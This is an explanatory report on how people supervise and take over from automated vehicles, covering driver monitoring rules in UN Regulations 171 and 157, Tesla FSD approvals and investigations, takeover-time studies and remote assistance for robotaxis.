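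Ana may also be wrong about what the car is doing. Under Regulation 171, a system that the driver has switched on can be active, steering and controlling speed, or on stand-by, doing neither. If Ana brakes harder than the system, it must not control the speed again until she takes a separate action to restore that control, but if she presses the accelerator and lets go, it resumes controlling it by itself. UNECE requires manufacturers to design against confusion about what the system is doing, but a driver who has just braked for a merging van could still assume that the car is keeping its distance when it isn't.

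Uneventful trips make these problems worse. Imagine a system that makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 trips. A commuter who makes 500 trips a year has a 0.999^500, or about 61%, chance of seeing no mistakes that year, so most such drivers would naturally relax. Yet 1,000 of them would together encounter about 500 dangerous mistakes a year.

### Calibrated trust

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. John Lee and Katrina See set out this idea in *Trust in Automation* (2004), which treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. For example, a driver may trust a car and still steer because she enjoys it. Too much trust can lead her to rely on the car in situations it can't handle, and too little can lead her to go without useful help.

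Lee and See also ask how finely a person's trust follows differences in a system's ability. Ana might rate her car as "pretty good" everywhere when it is excellent on a dry motorway and poor in low sun. Her trust could be right on average but dangerously high when the sun is in the camera.

Making the system better does not necessarily make the supervised car safer. If *f* is the rate of dangerous errors and *m* is the share of them that the driver fails to correct, uncorrected errors occur at the rate

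*f × m*

A system that makes a tenth as many errors is no safer in use if its drivers miss 50% of them instead of 5%. Nobody has shown that the two effects cancel out exactly, but UNECE warns in the introduction to the regulation that the better a system is, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it, to the point of mistaking it for full automation.

Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed this change in 2020. They lent cars to 20 volunteers for about a month. By the end, drivers of a Volvo that steered and kept its distance from the car ahead were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. The sample was small, but the researchers followed the same people on their ordinary journeys, which a laboratory study can't do.

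### How a car checks its driver

Carmakers try to counter inattention by monitoring the driver. The oldest common method measures torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. It is cheap but unreliable. A driver watching the road with a relaxed hand may apply too little force to register, while a weight hung on the wheel may register as a hand. When IIHS studied 14 people driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the cars issued 3,858 attention warnings, and about half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. A wheel that senses touch avoids some of these false alarms, but neither kind of sensor can detect where the driver is looking.

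Cameras that estimate the direction of a driver's head can detect when she turns to talk to a passenger, but they may miss her looking at a phone held just below the windscreen, since she can lower her eyes without moving her head. Tracking her eyes solves this problem, though dark glasses, glare or an awkward seating position can still stop the tracker from working. A driver may also look straight at a stopped car while thinking about something else, and UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring systems cannot directly assess this kind of disengagement.

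### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The regulation covers what it calls driver control assistance systems. They are off at the start of every trip, and a driver must switch them on deliberately with her seat belt fastened. She must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five litres of water. The car must monitor both her hands and her eyes, and looking at the dashboard counts as looking away.

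Suppose she looks down at her phone at 130 km/h and does not look up. The regulation sets the latest moment for each response:

| Seconds after she looks away | What the car must have done | Distance covered by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Asked her to look at the road | About 180 m |
| 8 | Strengthened the request, with sound or vibration | About 290 m |
| 13 | Told her to take unassisted control immediately | About 470 m |
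| 18 | Begun bringing itself to a safe stop | About 650 m |

A manufacturer may warn sooner or skip a stage. Requests for the driver to put her hands back on the wheel follow a slower schedule. The first comes within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the car can confirm she is watching the road. A stronger request follows no more than 10 seconds later. If the driver lets the car reach the final stage more than once, the car must disable the system for the rest of the trip.

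Five seconds is a long time to look away from a motorway, though an ordinary driver can do the same without any warning. The schedule limits how long a lapse can last but does little to help a driver who looks down two seconds before a hazard appears. It may also have a loophole, because a glance at the road as short as 200 milliseconds can count as renewed attention. In principle, a driver could look up for a fifth of a second in every five. UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy against repeated glances away but lets them decide the details.

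### Hands off, eyes on

The first version of the regulation was written for drivers with their hands on the wheel and left blank paragraphs for hands-off rules. The 01 series of amendments filled them in. These amendments allow cars to skip the hands-on requests and to begin manoeuvres themselves, according to *UN R171* (2024), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A United Nations notice (2025) made the amendments binding from 26 September 2025. The driver must still watch the road, so the car checks the driver's attention with a camera instead of through the steering wheel.

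A further package, the 02 series, lets the system begin manoeuvres on roads other than motorways and while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It also strengthens driver monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the record of the January 2026 expert meeting that reviewed the draft. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked much the same. The chair of the drafting group replied that each package added new uses and was not meant to repair safety problems in the previous one. This does not answer the question, since a rule can work as intended and still lead to more crashes. Norway also objected that the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The UN committee nevertheless adopted the package in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2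 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

Negotiators have also argued about which roads should qualify. A proposal from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), defines a "highway-like road" as one with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier or gap between the two directions of traffic, and no pedestrian crossings, railway crossings or junctions at road level. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on such roads at up to 130 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's expert said the concept was incompatible with his country's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring. The expert group sent the proposal forward for a vote in November 2026.

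### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that steers in towns as well as on motorways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel in suitable conditions, according to The Next Web (2026). The approval rests partly on Regulation 171 and partly on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets a national authority approve new technology that existing rules do not cover. BMW and Ford already had approvals for hands-off driving on motorways, RDW notes.

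RDW softened its safety claim after the announcement. Juurikas (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) officially approved in Netherlands*, quotes RDW as calling the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* calls it "at least as safe". Both versions attribute the safety to strict monitoring of the driver, so RDW was judging the car and driver together. Within a week of the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, sent RDW questions about it (*Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026).

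Electrek (2026) reports that the test programme included 1.6 million kilometres on European roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios. That is enough to find common faults but far too little to measure the risk of death. Even if nobody had died in those 1.6 million kilometres, the data would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than about one fatal crash per 530,000 km. Human drivers in rich countries typically cover more than 100 million kilometres per fatal crash. RDW has increased its supervision of the cars in use, which is sensible because only a large fleet will produce the missing evidence.

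### What investigators have found in the United States

American regulators do not approve a driver assistance system before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards and can press for a recall. It began examining Tesla's Autopilot in 2021, after cars using it hit stationary emergency vehicles, and closed the main investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency could work out for 109 crashes how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds.

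Those five seconds show that the cars were failing as supervised systems, because the software and the driver both missed the hazard when either could have prevented the crash. The count does not show how Autopilot compares with ordinary driving, because the agency had no reliable figure for how far people drove with Autopilot on and could not count the times a driver stepped in and nothing happened.

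Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added stronger warnings through a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. The agency was right to doubt that more warnings would be enough, because drivers can learn to satisfy a warning without paying more attention. In the IIHS study of 14 Tesla drivers, people responded to reminders faster as the weeks passed, but they also spent more time on non-driving activities around the time of the reminders.

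FSD is now the subject of two further cases. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million cars after reports that they had run red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). In March 2026 the agency raised the other case, about poor visibility, to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. According to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Reuters reporting, the suspected fault is that when glare, dust or something else impairs the cameras, the system neither detects the problem properly nor warns the driver in time. The agency had linked nine crashes to it, one of them fatal, and was examining six more. In several of the crashes, the car lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

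This fault is particularly hard for a supervisor to handle. She can watch more carefully at sunset if she knows that her car performs poorly in low sun, but she relies on the car to warn her when its cameras are performing poorly in conditions that look fine to her. The Dutch approval came less than a month after the agency's decision. RDW, the Dutch authority, stresses that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, so the American crashes do not settle whether the European version is safe, and the Dutch approval is not evidence for the safety of the American version.

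### Does driver assistance prevent crashes?

IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems in March 2024. It examined how 14 systems monitored drivers, how they escalated warnings and whether they stopped the car safely when a driver did not respond. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one, from Lexus, acceptable. None was rated good. The ratings measure design rather than crashes, but they suggest that many cars then on sale did not ensure the level of supervision that their makers relied on.

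Crash records and insurance claims are more direct evidence of safety. In July 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on both for Nissan and BMW cars with different levels of equipment. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. Such studies compare cars with and without a system, usually without data on whether it was on at the time, so they could miss a modest benefit or harm. They also cover older and simpler systems than FSD. Still, a large safety gain should have been visible, and manufacturers who claim one have to explain why independent researchers did not find it.

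Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, when a crash is close, and the driver drives the rest of the time. It adds the machine's quick reactions without turning the driver into a bored supervisor. With a Level 2 system, the driver also has to supervise hours of automated steering, which most drivers would have done well themselves.

### Sharing the wheel or trading it

Better monitoring addresses inattention after it has set in. Another approach is to design the steering so that the driver stays involved throughout.

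In traded control, either the person or the machine has full control at any moment. When Ana turns the wheel, the system disengages, and it later resumes steering. In shared control, both steer at once. The system gently pushes the wheel towards its planned path, and Ana feels the push and can follow or resist it. The car responds to the combined force. Engineers call this haptic shared control because the driver and the system communicate through touch.

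Traded control makes it clear who is steering, as long as the driver knows which mode is on. But she has nothing to do for long periods and then has to take over the whole task at once. Shared control keeps her hands and attention occupied, though it takes some effort and she occasionally has to steer against the machine. It also makes responsibility less clear, because after a crash it can be hard to tell whose steering put the car where it was.

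### The Delft experiment

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested both designs at Delft University of Technology. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and mostly students and researchers, wore virtual-reality headsets in a fixed simulator and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car kept to 50 km/h on a two-way country road, and participants had no pedals. On each run of about 100 seconds, they had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the oncoming lane.

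Each participant made one run without automation and then four with each design, in random order. In every automated run, the system's planned path led into a motorcyclist, as if the system had failed to detect him, and the car would hit him unless the participant steered away. No warning sounded. Under traded control, the automation gave up the steering when the driver's torque passed 0.2 newton-metres, a very light touch, and began to take it back after the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. Afterwards participants gave scores from 1 to 10 to statements about, for example, whether they had felt in sufficient control and whether the car had understood their intentions.

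The researchers predicted that shared control would come out ahead on eight measures of behaviour. It did on four.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Time to react to the failure | Shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Strongest force on the wheel | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Closest approach to the motorcyclist, in seconds to collision | Longer, so safer (p = 0.03) |
| Number of interventions | Higher (p < 0.001) |
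| Steering conflict, steering reversals, jerkiness, distance from the planned path | No detectable difference |

The last of the four successes is weaker than it looks. Under traded control, the researchers counted an intervention when the driver took authority, but under shared control they counted one each time the driver's force began to oppose the machine's, which is bound to happen often when both are steering. They also used different events to time reactions in the two designs, so part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement. The gap to the motorcyclist does not have this problem, although the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

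They then tested 15 predicted links between behaviour and feelings, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her (β = −0.344, p = 0.001). The measure of conflict was

*conflict = −(driver's torque × automation's torque)*

which is positive when the two push in opposite directions, and which the researchers counted only above a small threshold. With 15 tests, one would expect nearly one false positive at the usual 5% level by chance alone. A strict correction would demand a p-value below 0.05/15, or about 0.003, and this result still passes.

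George and colleagues point out that the feeling of being understood was an illusion, because the automation followed a prerecorded path and could not respond to anybody's intentions. They conclude that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to create a sense of mutual understanding. This is useful for designing a comfortable car but worrying for calibrated trust, since smooth steering could make a driver feel understood by a system that is about to hit a motorcyclist.

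Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later reported more control (p = 0.014). The researchers considered complacency as an explanation, but it does not fit the finding that shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. They suggest instead that a late reaction needs a bigger movement, which makes drivers feel more in charge. The result would not be significant under the strict correction, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a driver's sense of control does not reliably indicate how much control she has.

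In written answers, participants described the forces under traded control as more invasive and said they disliked sudden changes of authority. They rated their feeling of responsibility fairly high in both designs. They felt less responsible on monotonous stretches, when their hands were idle, or when the wheel forced them into a move. Some said that distrusting the system made them feel more responsible.

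George and colleagues present these results as a trial of their method, and warn against generalising from 24 similar people in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. They also tested simple versions of both designs, without the audible warnings that a real car with traded control might have. A more important limit for supervision is that the researchers told participants the automation might cause collisions, and it then failed in every run. Total driving time was around 14 minutes, so participants had no time to develop the unearned trust that can build up over months. The experiment therefore shows how people intervene when they expect trouble, but not whether shared control would keep a commuter attentive for a year.

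### Names that promise too much

Drivers begin to form expectations of a system before they get into the car. In 2019 IIHS asked more than 2,000 people about several driver assistance systems, giving them only the systems' names and not the manufacturers'. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. The survey measured beliefs, not behaviour on the road, but a false belief of this kind is dangerous in someone who has to supervise the car.

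Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers from misleading customers about a system's abilities or level of automation in their information materials. National authorities decide which terms are misleading. This can be awkward, as when the Dutch authority, RDW, approved a product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) while stressing, as Electrek reports, that it is neither autonomous nor self-driving.

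California's DMV accused Tesla of deceptive marketing, and in December 2025 an administrative judge agreed that the company's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled buyers. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV first gave the company time to change its marketing, and in February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would avoid the suspension. Tesla kept the other name but added "(Supervised)", which qualifies the original claim without removing it.

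China restricted advertising across the whole industry after a fatal crash. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier at a motorway construction site, killing three students. The car had been driving with assistance at 116 km/h until seconds before the crash, when it issued a warning and the driver took over. The following month the industry ministry told about 60 representatives of carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". The ban applies whatever the quality of the system, so regulators don't have to argue over each product. But it can't undo the trust a driver develops when her car has taken her to work 500 times without a mistake.

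## Handing the driving back to a person

At Level 3 a person can stop watching the road but may have to drive again within seconds. The car is supposed to detect when it is nearing its limits and alert her in time. Safety depends on how much warning the car gives and on what happens if she responds slowly, badly or not at all.

### Who is driving during a handover

Suppose Ana is reading a book while her Level 3 car drives along a motorway. In a planned handover, the car detects well in advance that she will need to take over, for instance because her exit is two kilometres ahead. An urgent takeover request comes with little notice, perhaps because heavy rain has started or a sensor has failed. Ana can also override the car by taking the wheel unprompted, say to stop for coffee.

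After a planned or urgent request for a person to take over, the system keeps driving until the person takes control and becomes the driver, or until the car has stopped. A person who overrides the car becomes the driver when they ask it to disengage, according to SAE International's list of roles, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces.

SAE also expects the fallback user to respond to some failures without an alert from the car, so Ana may read but not sleep. If part of the suspension breaks, for example, she has to notice the lurch and take over.

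### From the alert to driving well

A takeover has several steps, which can overlap. Suppose the car asks Ana to take over because of a lane closure.

1. She hears the alert and realises that it comes from the car and not from her phone.
2. She looks up at the road.
3. She puts down the book and moves her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals.
4. She works out what is around her, including the closed lane, the lorry alongside and the motorcyclist behind.
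5. She decides whether to brake or change lanes.
6. She brakes or steers.

Ana usually has her hands on the wheel long before she understands the traffic, because she can find the wheel almost without thinking but has to look in several places to find the other vehicles. One glance in the mirror shows her where the motorcyclist is but not how fast he is approaching, so she has to look again. If the closure is near, she may have to act before she has finished checking.

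In *Take over!* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues asked drivers in a simulator to take over with either five or seven seconds left before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds made faster but generally worse decisions. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that simulator drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. A car at 130 km/h covers about 1.4 km in 40 seconds.

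### How long people take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request to take over (or from a hazard, if there was no request) until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

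Much of this variation depends on how long people had. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed 25 earlier studies, and Zhang and colleagues quote their averages for the warning times that researchers used most often:

| Time available | Average time taken |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

People took longer when they had more time. In another experiment, participants given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average to take over. A long takeover time may therefore mean that a driver was slow, or that she first checked the traffic carefully or finished another task. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

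Eriksson and Stanton also ran their own experiment on unhurried takeovers. Their 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, travelled at a simulated 70 mph while reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Reading made people slower and their times more variable. Since nobody was in a hurry, the longest time does not show how fast that person could have reacted in an emergency.

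*'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) advises designers to plan for the range of takeover times, not only the average. If 2% of drivers need longer than a car allows, a fleet that makes 10,000 takeover requests a day will get about 200 late responses, however good the average is. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread rise together (r = 0.82), so anything that delays the typical driver probably delays the slowest drivers even more.

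### Phones, sleep, age and the form of the alert

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is the best way to isolate the effect of a single change.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower | Statistically significant |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 s slower | Statistically significant |
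| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower | Five studies or fewer |
| Alert by sound or by vibration, compared with a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster for each | Five studies or fewer |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster | Five studies or fewer |

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 48 metres during the delay caused by holding a phone. A person holding a phone must put it down before steering, which probably explains why a hands-free screen causes a much shorter delay. This is a reason to let people watch films on the car's own display, which the car can also switch off when they have to take over, as UN rules for Level 3 require.

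The figure of 1.19 seconds is for people who had only closed their eyes, so it probably understates the danger of falling asleep. Someone who wakes from sleep may be groggy for minutes.

The researchers found no consistent effect of age on takeover time. Groups with a higher average age were somewhat slower (r = 0.22), but age had no significant effect in a model that accounted for factors such as urgency and handheld devices. Older people who volunteer for simulator studies may be fitter than others their age, so these results are weak evidence about frail drivers.

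Evidence supports alerting drivers through several senses at once. When the driver needs to take over from Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the system shows messages on two screens, lights the steering wheel red, tightens the seat belt and sounds a chime, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025).

### What simulators cannot show

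Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator usually suspect that something is about to happen. They also tend to face several takeover requests in an hour, whereas an owner might go months without an urgent one. The second takeover was one second faster than the first, so averages from repeated trials probably underestimate how long an owner would take.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out two further limits of their meta-analysis. Its averages hide the people who took much longer to take over, who are the ones likely to crash. It also measured how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove.

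Alexander Eriksson, Victoria Banks and Neville Stanton compared 26 simulator drivers with 12 people who used a Tesla's Autopilot on a public motorway. The drivers on the road generally resumed control faster, and results from the two settings correlated strongly. Simulators may therefore be good for comparing designs even if the takeover times measured in them are wrong. However, the Tesla drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and none of the takeovers was an emergency. The comparison may not hold for drivers who are absorbed in reading and suddenly have to take over, which researchers cannot safely test on a real motorway.

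Level 3 cars in ordinary use should eventually provide better evidence, but Hua and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that little was known about how safe they were on the road. US crash records up to June 2025 contained no crashes involving Mercedes's or BMW's Level 3 systems. This is weak evidence of safety, because BMW offered its system only in Germany and Mercedes's worked only in heavy, slow traffic on certain American motorways. Hua and colleagues conclude from existing studies that ten seconds is often enough for a driver to take over after an undemanding activity. A sudden obstacle or an absorbing task may require more time, and they find no universally accepted threshold.

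### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

UN Regulation No 157 governs Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It covers their use on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or gap between the two directions of traffic. The version adopted in 2020 limited speed to 60 km/h and did not permit lane changes. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed them.

After a takeover request, the car must keep driving and strengthen the alert within four seconds. If Ana still does not respond, the car must start bringing itself to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 km/h it covers this distance in the meantime:

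*130 ÷ 3.6 × 10 ≈ 361 metres*

Under the regulation, the car must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² in this kind of stop, which adds about 163 metres. For a planned event, such as the end of the road on which the system may operate, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before reaching the event. It therefore needs information about the event at least 524 metres ahead, compared with about 200 metres at the old speed limit. Car sensors may not be reliable at that distance, so a fast Level 3 car needs good maps or warnings from outside the car.

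When something unexpected happens, the car must ask Ana to take over as soon as it detects the problem. She may then have much less than ten seconds before the car reaches the hazard. The system must keep driving during the ten seconds, which includes dealing with the hazard if it can.

Regulation 157 makes two exceptions. If a collision is imminent, the car can brake hard or swerve without waiting for Ana, and if she grabs the wheel during this manoeuvre, the system may keep driving until the danger has passed. If the vehicle or the automated system fails severely, the car may begin stopping immediately. The regulation accepts that a system in this state may no longer meet all the requirements, so an attentive person is especially valuable here.

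### Checking that someone can take over

*Fallback user* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines a fallback user as someone who can intervene within a time suited to the activities the car permits. A car that gives more warning can therefore allow more absorbing activities. The car also has to check that the user has not fallen asleep or left the seat. Hua and colleagues report that studies have documented people sleeping, leaving the driver's seat and driving under the influence while using automated systems.

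Under Regulation 157, the car treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, have confirmed her availability within the last 30 seconds. It then warns her at once and must issue a takeover request if she doesn't respond within 15 seconds. Suppose Ana falls asleep, the car takes the full 45 seconds to issue the request, and it begins to stop ten seconds later. By then it will have travelled for 55 seconds, or nearly two kilometres at 130 km/h. The system is driving throughout, so the delay is dangerous mainly if it needs her to take over during that time.

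In June 2026, a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, which became UN Regulation 185 and include a criterion on where the user looks. A May amendment changed the wording of this criterion from gaze directed to "a" driving task relevant area to "the" driving task relevant area, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Guidance proposed by the Netherlands, the UK, Canada and the ETSC, the European road safety group, defines this area as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, the user may need to look at only one of these zones or at several, depending on the system and the situation.

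A car that lets the fallback user read cannot also require them to watch the road for the whole trip. Checking where they are looking is most useful during a handover, when a glance through the windscreen might be enough to take over on an empty road but not to change lanes.

Under other draft guidance, the car would continuously give the user enough information to take over, for example through ambient lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour. Under another proposal, GlobalAutoRegs reports, manufacturers would test with people who resemble the expected users, not only with engineers. This would help with one weakness of the takeover studies, though not with the shortage of real emergencies.

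Regulators have also considered whether an automated system could switch to driver assistance when it hands control to a person, instead of leaving them to drive unaided. In December 2025, Germany and the UK proposed allowing this, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. It could give Ana time to settle in while the car still helps with the steering. But she would already be the driver, and might wrongly think the car was still responsible. Regulation 157 forbids an automatic switch to this kind of continuous assistance, and in May 2026 the UN expert group listed the question among its topics for future work.

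### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

Carmakers have repeatedly announced Level 3 systems and then withdrawn them. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper by eleven companies including Audi, BMW and Daimler, used Level 3 pilots for traffic jams and motorways as development examples. Audi gave up its planned traffic-jam system in 2020. Honda launched the first approved system in Japan in 2021, followed by Mercedes in 2022 and BMW in 2024. Mercedes has since dropped its system, and BMW reportedly plans to do the same. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025, according to Reuters.

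Cost explains at least some of the withdrawals from Level 3, and other companies and governments are still moving towards it. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer "eyes-off" driving in 2028. That December, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models, from Changan and BAIC, for use on designated roads.

Critics think companies should go straight to cars that never need a person to take over. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, reached this view after letting employees use a motorway system in the early 2010s. Cameras filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that it was hard for them to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The employees were supposed to be supervising, so their behaviour is at least as much evidence against Level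 2 as against Level 3. But the loss of awareness Krafcik described also affects a Level 3 user, who is allowed to look away.

Defenders reply that a Level 3 car does not depend on the person if it can stop safely when they don't respond. In April 2026, SAE International proposed guidance that would require automated systems to aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not they have a fallback user, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A car that could do this reliably whenever it reached its limits or something failed would effectively be a Level 4 car that also offered the person a chance to drive, which would resolve most of the critics' objections.

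Not all of the first Level 3 cars met that standard. Hua and colleagues report that the Mercedes and BMW systems stopped in their own lane and could not pull over to the shoulder, while Honda's could move to the outer lane or the shoulder if there was one. Stopping in lane is fairly safe in a traffic jam because the cars behind are moving slowly. It is much more dangerous on a motorway at 130 km/h, so the defenders' reply is weaker for the faster systems that UN rules now permit.

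A person can also respond too soon, and the car's ability to stop does not solve that problem. Ana might look up, seize the wheel after three seconds and steer into the lorry beside her. During a takeover request, Regulation 157 lets the system switch off once she is holding the wheel and appears attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead is enough to count as attentive, so she could meet both conditions without having seen the lorry.

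## Helping or driving a vehicle from a distance

A robotaxi has nobody on board who can take over when it gets stuck, so its operator employs people elsewhere to help it over a mobile data connection. Depending on the company, they may answer a question, draw a route or steer the car. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these workers do. Their replies are the most detailed public account of this work so far.

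### Monitoring, assisting and driving

In remote monitoring, a distant person watches a vehicle's position, condition or camera images but does not affect how it moves. In remote assistance, the person also gives the vehicle advice or a route, and in remote driving, the person controls it directly. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants who help Aurora's driverless lorries with dispatchers, who can tell a human driver that a road is closed but can't steer the lorry.

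One job may combine monitoring and advising. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its staff monitor the fleet and advise cars that request help. Waymo's assistants, by contrast, do not watch the cars between requests.

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by whether the remote person performs the driving task, which includes watching the road and responding to it. This suggests checking, in doubtful cases, whether the car would brake for a cyclist who appeared while the person's connection was frozen for a second. If it would, the car's own system is driving, but if it would not respond until the person did, the person is driving, however slowly the car is moving.

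| Case | What the distant person decides | What the car does | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a path around a parked van | Where the car goes next | Sets its speed, gives way, and can wait or refuse | Assistance |
| Answering "may I pass this bus?" | Whether the car may proceed | All the steering, braking and watching | Assistance |
| Nudging a stuck car forward | When it moves | Depends on the design | Assistance if the car still brakes for obstacles by itself, otherwise driving |

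Waymo gave Markey an example of the first case, in which a car waited to take an assistant's route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The length of the path also affects how much of the driving a person does. In 2019 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that workers in Colombia were setting waypoints every five to ten seconds for Kiwibot's food-delivery robots in Berkeley. The robots turned their own wheels, but the workers were doing much of the driving because they decided every few seconds where the robots went next.

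Waymo has also built a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

Answering the question about the bus may have the worst consequences of the three, even though it involves no steering, because the car may treat the answer as permission to do something dangerous. The difference between assisting and driving is who operates the car, but an assistant can still have a great deal of influence over what the car does.

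### A request from start to finish

Suppose Ana orders a robotaxi to a hotel where cones block part of the entrance and a porter is directing traffic. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey how its cars handle unusual traffic controls at pick-up points.

1. The car detects that the situation is unusual and comes to a safe stop.
2. It sends a request for help, with information about the scene and a proposed plan, such as waiting for the lane to clear.
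3. An agent looks at the scene through the car's outside cameras.
4. She approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage.
5. The car checks her suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment, and does not move if something is in the way.
6. If this fails, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's process is similar, but its software sends each request only to an agent certified for that type of question. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, agents answer within seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before the agent answers.

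### What the companies disclosed

Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions, police and other complex events. None of the other six companies has assistants abroad. Only Florida requires remote operators to be in the United States, according to a letter from Markey's office.

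The companies also gave figures for delay, the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. The table combines their letters with later answers from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the inquiry.

| Company | Where assistants work | Stated one-way delay | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
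| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

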